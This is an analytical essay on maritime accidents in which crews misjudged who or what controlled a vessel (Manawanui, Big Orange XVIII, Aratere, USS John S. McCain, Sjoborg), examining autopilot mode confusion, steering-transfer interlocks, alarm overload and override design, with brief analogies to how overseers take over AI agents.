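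Switching from autopilot to hand steering would have shown which explanation was right, because the thrusters would have started to respond only if the autopilot was on and they had not failed. They did respond within about 20 seconds once someone made the switch. This switch was also the first step on the bridge card, a short emergency procedure, for a thruster control failure. If it had no effect, the second step was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. Even with the wrong diagnosis, the officers would have regained control by following the card's first step, and the second step would also have stopped the acceleration.

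Other clues were subtler. Both thrusters had stopped following their controls at the same moment, which would take either two failures or one shared failure. The ship also held 340° steadily with a strong wind on its starboard quarter, when a ship without working steering would probably have wandered. But an officer two minutes from a reef has little time to weigh these clues, and pressing a button is much quicker.

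### The panel, the alarm and the training

A screen on the bridge showed whether the ship was in autopilot. According to ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*, the chief of the navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, told reporters that the officer at the controls should have leaned over to a panel and checked whether its screen showed autopilot. The panel was therefore within reach, but the need to lean over suggests that the watchkeeper could not easily read it while looking at the thruster controls or out of the window. His remark does not establish how large or bright the word was. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* printed a photograph of the bridge with the autopilot button and the thruster controls marked separately.

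The chart alarm began 33 seconds after the first order that had no effect and went off again later. Nobody on the recording commented on it, and the Court's timeline doesn't include its cause. Nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the chart system, so it had no approved route for this task to compare with the ship's track. The alarm was most likely about the ship's position or something near the ship. Such an alarm might have made the danger more vivid to the officers, but they could already see the land, and it would not have helped them discover that the autopilot was still on.

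The navy required its officers to hold a platform endorsement, a certificate that they understood a particular ship's systems and handling. Neither the commanding officer nor the supervisor had one, and the supervisor had not finished the thruster courses. The watchkeeper had one, but the Court found that he had not been eligible for it because he had not completed the required training. The navy had no authoritative document setting out the minimum qualifications for the ship. The crew had planned engineering emergency drills for that morning but skipped them because the reef was so close.

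Better training might have helped the watchkeeper in the first two minutes, but there is some evidence that it would not have been enough once the wrong diagnosis had spread. An officer with both an endorsement and thruster training came to the bridge with the commanding officer 39 seconds before the grounding, and another endorsed officer took over the thruster controls after it. The autopilot still stayed on until 18:27:40. Colleagues were already describing the emergency as a loss of propulsion when these two officers arrived, and both seem to have started from that description.

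### Big Orange XVIII

The account of the earlier collision comes from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, now called Havtil. The Big Orange XVIII pumped chemicals into oil wells to improve their flow. On 8 June 2009 it was at the ConocoPhillips-operated Ekofisk field with 21 people aboard, waiting to work on a well at platform 2/4-X.

At 04:00 the captain took over the bridge from the second mate, who was on a first trip with the vessel, and changed from autopilot to manual steering for the approach. Two minutes later, the phone rang in the radio room next to the bridge. The captain put the autopilot back on, talked for about 30 seconds, and went back to the controls without switching the autopilot off.

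A vessel could enter the 500-metre safety zone around each platform only with permission and after going through a checklist. The second mate completed the checklist, on which the item "Auto Pilot Off" and tests of the normal and emergency manoeuvring systems were ticked. Ekofisk Radar, which monitored traffic in the field, gave permission at 04:11. It had not reacted when the vessel broke the 8-knot speed limit a few minutes earlier, and it did not point out that the vessel's course led straight towards the platforms.

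The captain planned to slow down, swing the vessel round and back it up to 2/4-X. When he tried to do this at 04:13, the vessel carried straight on. He turned both thruster handles through 180 degrees and gave full power to stop, but the vessel sped up. He thought the steering had a technical fault, so he activated the emergency steering and used the bow thrusters to try to keep clear of the platforms. The Big Orange went under a bridge between two structures, then passed 4 to 10 metres from the COSL Rigmar, a rig that could house 290 people. At 04:17 it hit the unmanned platform 2/4-W at about 9.7 knots.

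Nobody was physically injured. The impact pushed the vessel's bow in by about two metres. It also tore braces loose on the platform, bent a water injection pipe, displaced several wellheads and cracked two of the three legs, one of them around two-thirds of its circumference. ConocoPhillips had to stop production at another platform, 2/4-A, and planned to remove 2/4-W. Havtil calculated that the vessel's collision energy was up to six times what several nearby platforms were designed to withstand.

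The wrong diagnosis persisted after the collision. Just before impact, the captain radioed that the vessel had lost power. At 04:56 the rescue coordination centre told the regulator that a vessel had lost its engines and drifted under a platform. At 07:10, nearly three hours after the impact, ConocoPhillips was still reporting a loss of power and a collision speed of about 4.5 knots, less than half the actual speed.

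Havtil named as the direct cause that the captain tried to steer manually while the autopilot was on, when the manual controls could not override it. Behind this it found:

- an unclear division of work between the captain and the second mate, who had not had the training that the company's own procedure required
- a bridge culture that tolerated departures from procedure, including ticks for checks that nobody had made
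- a radar station that let the vessel in without making sure of the checks
- a captain who had averaged 8.5 hours of rest, against a required 10.

It also found that Wilhelmsen Ship Management, which ran the vessel, had not learned enough from a collision five years before. In March 2004 the supply ship Far Symphony, also with its autopilot on, hit the drilling rig West Venture. The officer on watch had not completed the checklist and was convinced the autopilot was off.

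The two crews lost track of the mode in different ways. The captain of the Big Orange made one unusual change because of an interruption, and 11 minutes passed before it mattered. The Manawanui's watchkeeper was changing modes every few minutes as part of the job, and his last change mattered after 99 seconds. He lost track despite the shorter gap, perhaps because one routine switch is easy to confuse with another. The Big Orange's checklist called for the right check before the vessel was in any danger, but somebody ticked it without looking. On the Manawanui, the right check was on a card for use after something had gone wrong, and nobody followed it.

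### Working out the mode afterwards

The Manawanui's officers could have read the steering mode from a panel, but the Court had to infer it from the voyage data recorder, which kept the ordered and actual movements of each thruster. An officer who knew the ship explained to the Court that in autopilot the starboard thruster steers while the port one stays pointing fore and aft, whereas in hand steering both move. The Court looked for these patterns in the recording and wrote that it "assessed" the ship to be in one mode or the other. The recorder presumably held no usable record of the mode itself.

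The time of 18:13:08 is approximate, because an officer steering by hand with only the starboard thruster could produce much the same pattern, and a change may only become visible some seconds after it happens. It is much more certain that the autopilot was on during the emergency, because the thrusters responded as soon as someone switched it off, and a voice on the recording said "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

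Havtil had less evidence because the Big Orange's console had no equipment for logging manoeuvring commands. The regulator relied on the bridge crew's accounts of what the captain did with the controls, and on radar plots and call logs for the rest. Later tests of the steering and thrusters found no fault, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A time-stamped log of mode changes would have shown whether the autopilot was still on in both cases.

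### Human error or poor design

The Court listed the direct causes of the Manawanui's loss: the ship was heading towards land, the crew lost awareness that the autopilot was on, and they misdiagnosed the problem and then failed to use the card. It called these a series of human errors, and the evidence for this is good. The Court found no sign of a power loss or a steering failure. The watchkeeper had switched between the two modes several times that evening, so he knew about both and how to change them. The indication was within reach, and the procedure was correct and short.

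In March 2026 the navy charged three officers. According to PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026), the charge sheet alleges that the watchkeeper negligently caused the loss of the ship, in part by failing to disengage the autopilot in time. It accuses the supervisor of inadequate supervision, and the commanding officer of being absent from the bridge so near a known reef and failing to ensure that the survey's risks were properly planned for. None had entered a plea at the time, and the commanding officer's lawyer had indicated she would defend the charges.

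The Court looked beyond the three officers and named twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision, haste and staff shortages, but not the design of the bridge equipment. It chose not to seek a single root cause because it thought this would hide how several factors interact. Its main recommendations fall into eight groups, one of which covers lifesaving gear in some detail, but none concerns how the ship shows which mode it is in. The Court also found that the ship's material state played no part. This means the equipment worked as its makers intended, and an investigator can accept that and still think it was badly designed.

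One argument against the design is that the same mistake keeps happening. Officers on the Far Symphony, the Big Orange and the Manawanui, working for different employers over twenty years, all moved hand controls that could not turn the ship and did not realise why. On the Manawanui, several people missed it for almost 13 minutes. In the terms that Lützhöft and Dekker used for the Royal Majesty, the mode was available but not observable, since somebody had to suspect the autopilot before looking at the panel. The controls were also misleading. Degani's accelerator overrode the cruise control when he pressed it, whereas these levers moved freely and did half of what they normally did. An officer who finds a lever dead may well look for the reason, but one who asks for full astern and feels the ship surge forward will more naturally suspect a fault.

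The three collisions do not establish how often this happens, because nobody has counted the approaches on which an officer noticed in time that the autopilot was still on. Havtil could not settle the design question because its investigation's mandate excluded analysing how people, technology and organisation worked together.

The obvious change, letting any firm movement of the levers switch the autopilot off, would mean that someone who knocked a lever by accident left the ship with nobody steering it, perhaps without anyone knowing. A message beside the levers, triggered when an officer moves them while the autopilot is on, would avoid that problem. The data for such a message was available on the Manawanui, because its recorder was storing the gap between the ordered and actual thruster angles throughout the emergency. The message would have to identify the autopilot as the reason the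 thrusters were not following the levers. The watchkeeper already knew that they were not, and a general warning of this would have fitted his mistaken diagnosis.

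## Aratere and USS John S. McCain: steering control at a different console

Unlike the Manawanui's officers, the crew of the ferry Aratere knew that the autopilot was on. In 2024 they pressed the button to take over from it, but the autopilot kept steering and the ferry ran aground. No one was injured. On the US destroyer John S. McCain in 2017, a sailor moved steering control to another console without meaning to, and the helmsman concluded that the steering had failed. The destroyer turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died.

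### A button whose effect depended on the ship's position

The main account of the Aratere's grounding is *Passenger and freight ferry Aratere, Grounding, Titoki Bay, Picton* (2026), the final report of New Zealand's official accident investigator, the Transport Accident Investigation Commission. The ferry left Picton for Wellington at 21:19 on 21 June 2024 with 48 people aboard. The night master was in command and also supervising a relieving master, who was getting to know the ship again and was directing its course.

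The autopilot stored the planned route as a series of waypoints, positions where the course changes. Off Mabel Island the route turned 3° to starboard, and at the next waypoint, the Snout, it turned 34° to starboard. The crew chose course mode, in which they had to press the "execute" button for each programmed turn. Once the ship passes a waypoint, the autopilot locks on to the turn at the next one, and the button then applies to that turn.

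The relieving master pressed the button at about 21:26:30, expecting the 3° turn. The ship had passed the Mabel Island waypoint 36 seconds earlier, so the autopilot instead began the turn meant for the Snout. It put the rudders 9° to starboard, and the ship turned out of the channel towards the shore.

An armed command is loaded and takes effect when someone presses a button. Here the command changed because the ship moved about 240 metres, although nobody touched a setting. The small turn also seems never to have been available, because the ship passed the waypoint at about 21:25:54 and the crew engaged the autopilot seven seconds too late, at 21:26:01. To get onto the new course, the relieving master would have had to adjust the heading by hand with a separate control.

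After the turn began, the electronic chart showed a new course of 73.8°. This is about 41° from the planned 033°, although the Commission gives the turn as 34°. Either figure is more than ten times the expected turn. The Commission does not say whether the new course was on the screen before the button was pressed. If it was, the relieving master could have caught the mistake only by reading the number and remembering what it should have been. An earlier interim report, *Passenger and freight Ferry Aratere, Grounding, Titoki Bay, Picton* (2024), mentions an optional setting that sounded an alarm as the ship approached a turn. The alarm would have warned of the Snout ahead without indicating that the ship had already passed Mabel Island.

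### The refused takeover

The night master noticed the turn on the chart after 31 seconds and ordered the helmsperson to take the wheel and steer hard to port. The crew could steer the Aratere from any of five consoles: the autopilot, the wheel, a console in the centre and one on each side of the bridge. They transferred control by pressing a button at the console that would receive it. Nobody on the bridge knew that the new steering system, three weeks in service, allowed a transfer only if the rudder commands at the two consoles agreed to within 2°.

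1. The autopilot had applied 9° of starboard rudder and the wheel stood at zero. When the helmsperson pressed the button, the two commands were too far apart, so the autopilot kept control.
2. The helmsperson turned the wheel hard to port, as ordered, which made the difference larger.
3. The officer of the watch ran over and pressed the same button, with the same result. The night master then tried at the centre console and failed too.
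4. At 21:27:43, with the ship making 13 knots, the night master put both engines full astern. The propellers took 21 and 38 seconds to start turning astern.
5. At 21:28:06 the crew switched to two small tillers on the centre console. These had a direct connection to the steering and overrode every other command. Both rudders moved to port.
6. By 21:28:50 the ship was aground.

The crew could have transferred control to the wheel either by turning it about 9° to starboard, towards the shore, and then pressing the button, or by holding the button down for five seconds, which forced the transfer whatever the two commands were. They had not been trained in either method, and the managers ashore did not know about the five-second hold. If the helmsperson had held the button from the first press, the wheel would have had control by about 21:27:10, nearly a minute before the tillers did. The Commission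 estimates a more than 90% chance that a trained crew would have taken control and avoided the grounding.

The rule was a sensible guard against unexpected turns. If the wheel is well over to port when it takes over from an autopilot steering straight ahead, the rudder swings at once. Crews line up the controls before a routine handover. In an emergency, the two commands differ because the person disagrees with the autopilot, so the rule blocked the transfers that mattered most.

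The ship kept turning, so the crew could tell that the transfer had failed, but the console did not show why. The Commission found that the crew received no clear feedback that the rudder commands had to match. It did not describe any light or message that appeared.

On 3 July 2025, the Aratere had another bad transfer as it approached a narrow channel. One rudder followed the manual steering while the other stayed with the autopilot. The crew broke off the approach and regained control. Kongsberg, which made the steering system, reproduced the problem and traced it to the 2° limit. It then widened the limit to 15° and added the system's status to the console screen.

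With the wider limit, the helmsperson's first press would have worked, but a press after turning the wheel hard to port would not have. The table is based on the assumptions that the autopilot was still commanding 9° to starboard and that hard to port was 32°, the angle the port rudder reached under tiller control.

| Wheel position at the press | Difference from autopilot | 2° limit | 15° limit | Five-second hold |
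|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9° to starboard | 0° | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers |
| Zero | 9° | Blocked | Transfers | Transfers |
| Hard to port | 41° | Blocked | Blocked | Transfers |

The ferry retired on 18 August 2025, so the new settings had less than seven weeks of use on it.

### A like-for-like replacement

The old steering system had moved control between consoles whether or not their commands matched. Interislander, the ferry's operator, replaced it in May 2024 because spare parts were becoming hard to find. The company regarded the new system as like-for-like, although it came from a different manufacturer.

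The term "like-for-like" was correct in one sense. Classification societies, which certify that ships meet technical standards, use it for equipment with equivalent specifications and performance, as the new system had. But their definition did not cover settings such as the procedure for moving control between consoles. Interislander's procedure for managing changes also exempted like-for-like replacements, as such procedures typically do, so the company had a reason to skip a structured comparison of the two systems. The Commission considers it virtually certain, its term for a probability above 99%, that such a comparison would have found the difference.

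Several people came close to closing the gap:

- The first project manager filed a form saying that the bridge crew needed training from the manufacturer. Nobody acted on it, and the contract with Kongsberg excluded technical advice and on-site help.
- A contractor who was overseeing the installation noticed that the manual was generic and recommended one written for the ship. By then no single person was in charge of the project, and nobody followed this up before the grounding.
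- During sea trials, a Kongsberg technician gave one master a five-minute handover, and that master passed on what he or she had understood when there was a chance. The trials tested the equipment but did not require the crew to show that they could use all its functions.

The Aratere then made 83 crossings without an accident. These were weak evidence that the crew could take over in an emergency, because they normally lined up the controls before transferring control, and in that case the old and new systems behaved alike. The crew had already had one problematic transfer between consoles, and they had told managers about frequent alarms on the new system. The managers assured them that the system was safe while they worked on the problem.

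The Commission gave equal prominence to teamwork on the bridge. The night master had not held a thorough briefing, and was acting as both instructor and co-pilot, the person who checks the pilot's actions. The officer of the watch, who normally did that checking, was busy with other tasks. This helps explain why the wrong turn began and continued unnoticed for 31 seconds. The unfamiliar steering system better explains the next 65 seconds, between the night master noticing the turn and the rudders moving to port.

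### How steering moved on the John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait at about 20 knots. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, describes the sequence of events in detail. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the American investigation's conclusions, and the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted its 27 findings.

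The bridge had a helm station for steering and a lee helm station that could take over the engines. That morning the helmsman was controlling both steering and engines from the helm. The commanding officer saw him struggling and ordered the lee helm to take control of thrust (engine power). The crew began the transfer at about 05:20, and in the process someone moved steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering at about 05:21.

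This was possible because the ship was in backup manual mode, which bypassed the steering computer. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau explains that in this mode any station could take steering or thrust without permission from the station that had it. According to the Navy's report, as quoted on the blog of TapRooT, a vendor of accident investigation methods, every other station had a standing "offer of control" that a sailor could accept through a drop-down menu. Soule writes in an online summary of the NTSB's analysis that backup manual was the ship's usual setting, despite its name.

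The NTSB thought the transfer probably came from the lee helm alone, but it could not establish who made it. Soule notes that the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch both said they had been trying to transfer thrust.

The ship had needed some starboard rudder to hold its course against the current. Nobody was applying it any more, so the ship began turning to port, towards the tanker. Two further actions made the turn sharper.

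The crew normally kept the throttles for the two propeller shafts ganged, or linked, so that moving one also moved the other. Transferring thrust control to another station unlinked them, and the lee helmsman did not realise that they had to be linked again by hand. Just after 05:22 the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, and the lee helmsman slowed only the port engine. About two minutes before the collision, the port shaft was logged at 66 revolutions a minute and the starboard shaft at 90. The stronger thrust on the starboard side pushed the bow further to port. Between 05:22 and 05:23 the rate of turn rose from about 0.2° to 0.5° per second.

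The second came from aft steering, an emergency station at the stern. Sailors there responded to the reported failure by taking control twice within 17 seconds at about 05:23. Control briefly returned to the helm in between. During the second takeover, they tested the steering by turning the rudder 33° to port. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau thought these repeated changes had probably added to the confusion on the bridge about who was steering.

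The tanker's bow struck the destroyer's port side just before 05:24, about three minutes after the helmsman's report. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*, one sleeping compartment flooded in less than a minute, and ten of the twelve sailors in it died. Another 48 sailors were injured.

The NTSB concluded that steering had been available throughout. As on the Manawanui, the crew thought the machinery had failed when the problem was who or what had control of it. The ship control console had an emergency-override-to-manual button that would have returned steering control to the bridge. The NTSB found that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision.

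### The touchscreens and the Navy's account

The screens showed signs of what had changed, but these were easy to overlook. The news organisation ProPublica built a three-dimensional replica of the two stations from manuals, photographs and interviews. *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes how easily a sailor could miss which station had the steering or whether the engines were working together. The Navy's manual did not mention the button that linked the throttles. The replica is not an exact record of that morning, since consoles and software varied from ship to ship and ProPublica had to estimate some settings. But it is consistent with the NTSB's finding that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely.

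The Navy's report came out in 2017, nearly two years before the NTSB's. According to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), it attributed the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It listed poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor and found that nobody on the bridge was properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. It also faulted the commanding officer for ignoring advice to bring the larger port-entry team to the bridge sooner.

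The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* places the probable cause higher in the chain of command, in the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The two accounts agree that the sailors did not understand the console but differ in how much of the failure they attribute to the ship.

On the transfer, the evidence better supports the NTSB's account. The ship's written procedures did not describe how to move control between stations, so the sailors had no adequate procedure to follow. They could also qualify without demonstrating a transfer. Several had come temporarily from another destroyer with a significantly different steering system, and the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found that they had not been given training to make up for the difference. The McCain's system was only about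 a year old. The Navy had in effect treated experience on two different systems as interchangeable, much as Interislander did with its old and new ones.

The Navy is more critical of what happened afterwards. The crew did not follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, which included warning nearby ships by radio. The commanding officer also changed the arrangement of the controls while close to other vessels. Staffing both stations earlier would have left more room for error.

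The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. One was to run these systems in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. Others covered written procedures for transferring control, a description of throttle linking in the manuals, and a requirement that sailors demonstrate a transfer before qualifying. The NTSB also asked the Navy to follow the design standard ASTM F1166 when it modernised such systems.

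Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reports that the Navy was to replace touchscreen throttles with mechanical ones. Two levers side by side would make a mismatch between the throttles much easier to see and feel. But they would not show a helmsman that the steering had moved to another station, and physical levers misled the Manawanui's officers.

### What a takeover design needs

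The simplest fix for either ship's problem would have made the other ship's accident more likely. If every transfer on the McCain had needed agreement from both stations, nobody could have taken the steering by mistake, but an inattentive sailor at one station could have delayed an urgent takeover. If the Aratere's consoles had always acted on the latest press, the night master's order would have worked, but so would an accidental press. Designers of AI agents face the same trade-off when they decide how an overseer can take over.

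Designers could separate routine transfers from emergency ones. A routine transfer can wait until the commands at both stations match and both stations have acknowledged it. An emergency transfer should take a single deliberate action that works whatever the other controls are doing. Both ships already had something like an emergency transfer. The Aratere had the five-second hold and the tillers, and the McCain had the override button. But nobody on the Aratere knew about the hold, the crew reached the tillers only after a minute, and nobody pressed the McCain's button when the steering seemed to fail.

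An emergency control therefore has to be easy to find from the action that people try first, which on the Aratere was a short press of the takeover button. As on the Manawanui, a message would have to explain why the action had no effect. Beside the Aratere's button, it could have read "Not transferred: wheel 0°, autopilot 9° starboard. Hold 5 seconds to force." Kongsberg later put the system's status on the screen, but the Commission does not give the wording.

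Alternatively, the new console could take control immediately but leave the rudder where it is until someone moves the new wheel. This would prevent the sudden swing that the 2° rule was meant to avoid, without blocking anyone from taking control. However, the wheel might be at zero for a few seconds while the rudder was at 9°, and a helmsperson who did not know this could misjudge the next movement.

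The McCain needed a signal at the station that had lost control. The helmsman noticed the problem first, and a sound and the words "Steering now at lee helm" next to the wheel would have pointed to the right explanation. The NTSB's findings describe the lee helmsman in particular as acutely fatigued, and an indication at the lee helm alone would have depended on that sailor noticing it in the middle of another task. The sound should be brief because it would also accompany every routine transfer, and some of the Aratere's crew already felt overloaded by alarms.

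Limiting each command to one change would also help. On the McCain, an order to transfer thrust control ended with the steering at another station and the throttles unlinked. The system could keep the throttles linked during a thrust transfer and require a separate confirmation before transferring steering.

For armed commands such as "execute", the display could show the result before anyone presses the button, for example "Next turn: 34° to starboard". Alternatively, the command could expire when the ship passes a waypoint, so that the next press would bring up the new turn for confirmation instead of starting it. This adds a press at ordinary turns, which is a minor inconvenience when the turns are minutes apart but a nuisance in a winding channel.

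Neither accident investigation tested these designs, and each design could have faults that appear only in use. However, a crew member could easily have found the Aratere's original fault during sea trials in open water by turning the wheel away from the autopilot's rudder angle and pressing the takeover button.

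## Sjoborg, 2019: thrusters limited by an automatic protection mode

The supply ship Sjoborg lost most of its thruster power, unlike the Aratere and the John S. McCain, where the steering worked at full strength but responded to the wrong console. In the early hours of 7 June 2019, the Sjoborg was unloading beside Statfjord A, an oil platform in the Norwegian North Sea, when a protective function cut all its thrusters to 10–15% of their maximum power. Two of them then shut down, and the wind pushed the ship into the platform. The crew had been getting alarms for 45 minutes, but none of the alarms the investigators list mentioned the limit.

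The main account of the collision is Petroleumstilsynet's *Gransking av kollisjon mellom forsyningsfartøyet Sjoborg og Statfjord A* (2019), an investigation by the Norwegian regulator now called Havtil. The investigators interviewed the crew and inspected the ship but did no technical tests of their own. The explanation of what failed inside the equipment comes from Equinor, which operates the Statfjord A platform and had chartered the ship.

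### How dynamic positioning works

Dynamic positioning (DP) holds a ship in one place and on one heading using only its thrusters. The operator chooses the position, and a computer calculates the force needed to balance the wind, waves and current and commands the thrusters to produce it. Town, Karlsen and Hogenboom (2019) explain in *Safe Termination of DP Operations using Battery Hybrid DP Systems* that such a ship depends on three systems: the control computer, the thrusters, and the electrical supply that drives them.

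The Sjoborg belonged to DP class 2, so it should hold position after any single active component, such as a generator or a thruster, fails. On such ships, a program called a consequence analyser continually simulates the worst of these failures and sounds an alarm if the ship could no longer hold position after it. The Sjoborg had received a large battery in 2018. On the night of the collision, one generator fed one half of the main switchboard and the battery fed the other, with the two halves connected. This arrangement saves fuel, but a battery runs down, so the analyser also had to check that the battery could last long enough for the crew to finish safely after a failure, which on this ship meant 13 minutes.

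These precautions deal with losing one part of the ship's equipment while the rest keeps working. The limit applied to every thruster at once, so the spare thrusters didn't help.

### From a burnt port to a loss of thrust

The Sjoborg had arrived at 22:10 and lay on the platform's south side with its bow to the west. The wind was moderate, about 21 knots from the south-southwest, with waves of 1.4 metres. This put the ship upwind of the platform, where any drift would carry it towards the concrete legs. The sequence that Petroleumstilsynet takes from Equinor's investigation runs as follows:

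1. A unit that linked equipment to the ship's control network had a burnt port. A network cable was bent at the wrong radius, and the power supply to such units lacked the electrical isolation that stops a fault from spreading.
2. Interference from a defective component set off a "network storm", a flood of traffic that disrupts normal messages, in the blackout safety system.
3. The main switchboard lost its measurement of the electrical frequency.
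4. Load-reduction mode came on and held all thrusters to 10–15% of maximum power.
5. The thrusters turned at speeds that did not match the DP computer's commands.
6. Thrusters 1 and 3, two of the three at the bow, stopped automatically.

Load reduction protects the ship's electrical supply. When equipment draws more power than the generators can deliver, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, the generators disconnect and the ship blacks out, losing every thruster. Thrusters are usually the largest consumers on board, so reducing their power is the quickest way to relieve the generators. In a real overload, this also helps the ship hold position, because the thrusters keep some power instead of losing all of it.

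The regulator describes no overload on the Sjoborg. The ship had lost a measurement, and the protective function cut most of the thrust to protect a power supply that apparently wasn't in danger. The regulator does not explain why a missing measurement had this effect. The software may have treated the missing value as a low frequency, or the designers may have chosen reduced power as the safe response to a missing measurement.

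The Marine Technology Society's *DP Vessel Design Philosophy Guidelines Part 2* recommends instead that control systems which fail should generally leave equipment in its last ordered state. Designs should also recognise erroneous values and block any action based on them, because "it is safer to take no action than take the wrong action." Under that rule, the Sjoborg's thrusters would have kept full power while an alarm signalled the lost measurement.

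Under that rule, an overload that happened while the measurement was missing could black out the ship. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on where the ship is. An unnecessary cut in thrust does little harm in open water but can cause an accident a few metres upwind of a platform. The guidelines therefore leave the safe state to be decided for each application. AI companies face a similar choice when they switch a conversation to a weaker model as a safety precaution, since a false alarm takes away some of the ability the user was relying on.

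### Two protections working against each other

A second protective function automatically shut down the two bow thrusters. It seems likely that a mismatch between commanded and actual speed triggered it, because Petroleumstilsynet lists that mismatch just before the shutdowns, and the ship's owner, Skansi Offshore, later changed the "autostop" function on thrusters 1, 2 and 3. Stopping a thruster that doesn't follow its commands is sensible if the thruster is faulty, but these thrusters were slow because load reduction was limiting their speed.

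The Marine Technology Society says that a power management system that cuts thrust to prevent a blackout should notify the DP computer. Otherwise the computer may treat the resulting drift as an effect of wind or current. The Sjoborg's autostop function apparently needed the same information.

A propeller's thrust falls more slowly than its power, so a thruster with 10–15% of its power can still give roughly a quarter of its normal thrust on a ship that is barely moving. That might be enough in a moderate wind. But two of the three bow thrusters shut down, which left less than a tenth of the bow's normal thrust, assuming the three were equally powerful.

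The crew's last routine command may have contributed to the thrusters stopping. At 01:49 they set the DP system to move the ship 6 metres forward so that the platform's crane could reach more of the cargo, and both thrusters stopped within the same minute. Moving the ship takes more thrust than holding it still, which would have widened the gap between the thrusters' commanded and actual speeds. The regulator does not make this connection.

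It also gives no start time for the limit. Alarms about thrusters not matching their commands began at about 01:14, as would be expected if load reduction was already active. But the ship had been producing such alarms for weeks, so they do not establish when the limit began.

### What the alarms told the crew

The alarms on the night were numerous and, as far as the record shows, mostly accurate.

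| Time | Alarm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 01:04 | "Fault in B.O.S.S. system", port and starboard | Fault in the blackout safety system |
| 01:14–01:49 | "Heading out of limits" | The ship's heading was too far from the chosen one |
| 01:14–01:49 | "Thruster prediction error" | The thrusters were not delivering the commanded force |
| 01:16–01:46, seven times | Consequence analysis, battery time | After the worst single failure, the battery might not last the required 13 minutes |
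| 01:49 | "Autostop" and "not ready" for two bow thrusters | The thrusters had stopped |

The first alarm, the one closest to the source of the trouble, appeared on a screen of the ship's automation system. The engineer on watch in the engine control room did not consider it critical. The crew acknowledged the DP alarms, but they kept returning, more than 20 times in about 45 minutes. The crew were used to this and carried on unloading. The system's supplier had reportedly attributed some of the frequent alarms to electrical noise from the installation of the battery.

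Helge Såtendal, a marine consultant at Equinor, told a conference that the ship had produced 116 prediction alarms between 18 May and 7 June, or nearly six a day, according to Riviera Maritime Media's *Energy companies respond to vessel incidents and DP failures*. The "Thruster prediction error" alarm was the best clue that the thrusters were underpowered, but the crew had grown used to it. The officers on the Royal Majesty had similarly grown used to seeing the letters DR.

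According to Petroleumstilsynet, a technical failure and a programming error in the automation system also kept a critical fault from being reported on the bridge or in the engine control room. The report does not give the wording of this alarm or establish whether the alarm would have changed the outcome. Såtendal, however, said that no alarm came from the blackout safety system before the thrusters failed, and that one would have given the crew time to stop work. His first claim seems to contradict the fault alarms at 01:04, unless he meant the critical alarm that never got through.

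So the crew had a warning that something was wrong, but probably not that the ship had entered a mode in which it could barely hold position. Nepal and Gudmestad observe in *Alarm Handling Onboard Vessels Operating in DP Mode* that the alarms indicated all the deviations one problem had caused, but never the problem itself. Of the 40 DP operators and three simulator instructors they surveyed, about 62% thought it impractical, or lacked the flexibility, to give priority to the alarms that matter in critical operations. The sample is small and is weak evidence of how other ships' alarms perform, but it suggests that the Sjoborg's crew were not unusual in struggling to pick out the important ones.

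A single message could have linked the cause to the effect, such as "Frequency measurement lost. Blackout protection is limiting all thrusters to 15%." It would have needed to appear above the resulting alarms or replace them, because the crew could easily have acknowledged a twenty-first line in the same list along with the rest.

### Forty-five minutes and two minutes

The ship's written guidelines for this kind of work had four colour-coded levels. Green meant carry on. Blue, called "Advisory", meant inform the captain, the chief engineer and the client, and assess the situation. Yellow meant end the operation in a controlled way, and red meant stop at once. According to Petroleumstilsynet, every type of alarm between 01:04 and 01:49 required at least the blue response. The crew did not respond this way to any of them, and for some time had not been acting on such alarms during DP work.

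Following the guidelines would have involved the captain up to 45 minutes earlier. The ship might still have stayed where it was, because the blue level did not require anyone to stop unloading. The officers might not have found the fault either. After the collision, they spent more than an hour troubleshooting on the way back to port before restoring normal thrust at 04:13 by resetting the controllers of the blackout safety system and two generators.

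The crew would have done better to leave first and diagnose later, and the end of the accident gives some evidence that they could have. At about 01:50 the ship lost its heading and position, and the chief officer tried to take partial manual control. About a minute later the mast struck the platform's lifeboat station. The captain reached the bridge at about 01:52, as the stern hit one of the legs. He switched from DP to manual control and moved the ship slowly forward. It was clear of the lifeboat station by 01:55 and outside the 500-metre safety zone by 02:05, an average of roughly 1.6 knots. Since normal thrust returned only at 04:13, he presumably did this with the limit still in force and, perhaps, with two thrusters still stopped. The crew would have had more thrust and more room if they had left before those thrusters stopped.

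*Sensemaking in high-risk situations* (2019), a study of DP operators, lists noticing a degraded DP system and judging when and how to intervene by hand among the challenges they commonly face. On the Sjoborg, the operators needed to intervene while the ship still looked steady, because they had about a minute left once it was visibly moving.

### Damage and findings

Nobody was seriously hurt. A diesel hose that the crew had tied to the rail after use tore loose and knocked a deckhand over, and the regulator thought the hose's coupling could have killed someone in only slightly different circumstances. The collision wrecked equipment on the ship's mast and dented the hull. On the platform, it scraped about two square metres of concrete from a leg and put two lifeboats out of service. The remaining lifeboats could not safely serve all 276 people on board, so helicopters took 218 of them to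 nearby platforms.

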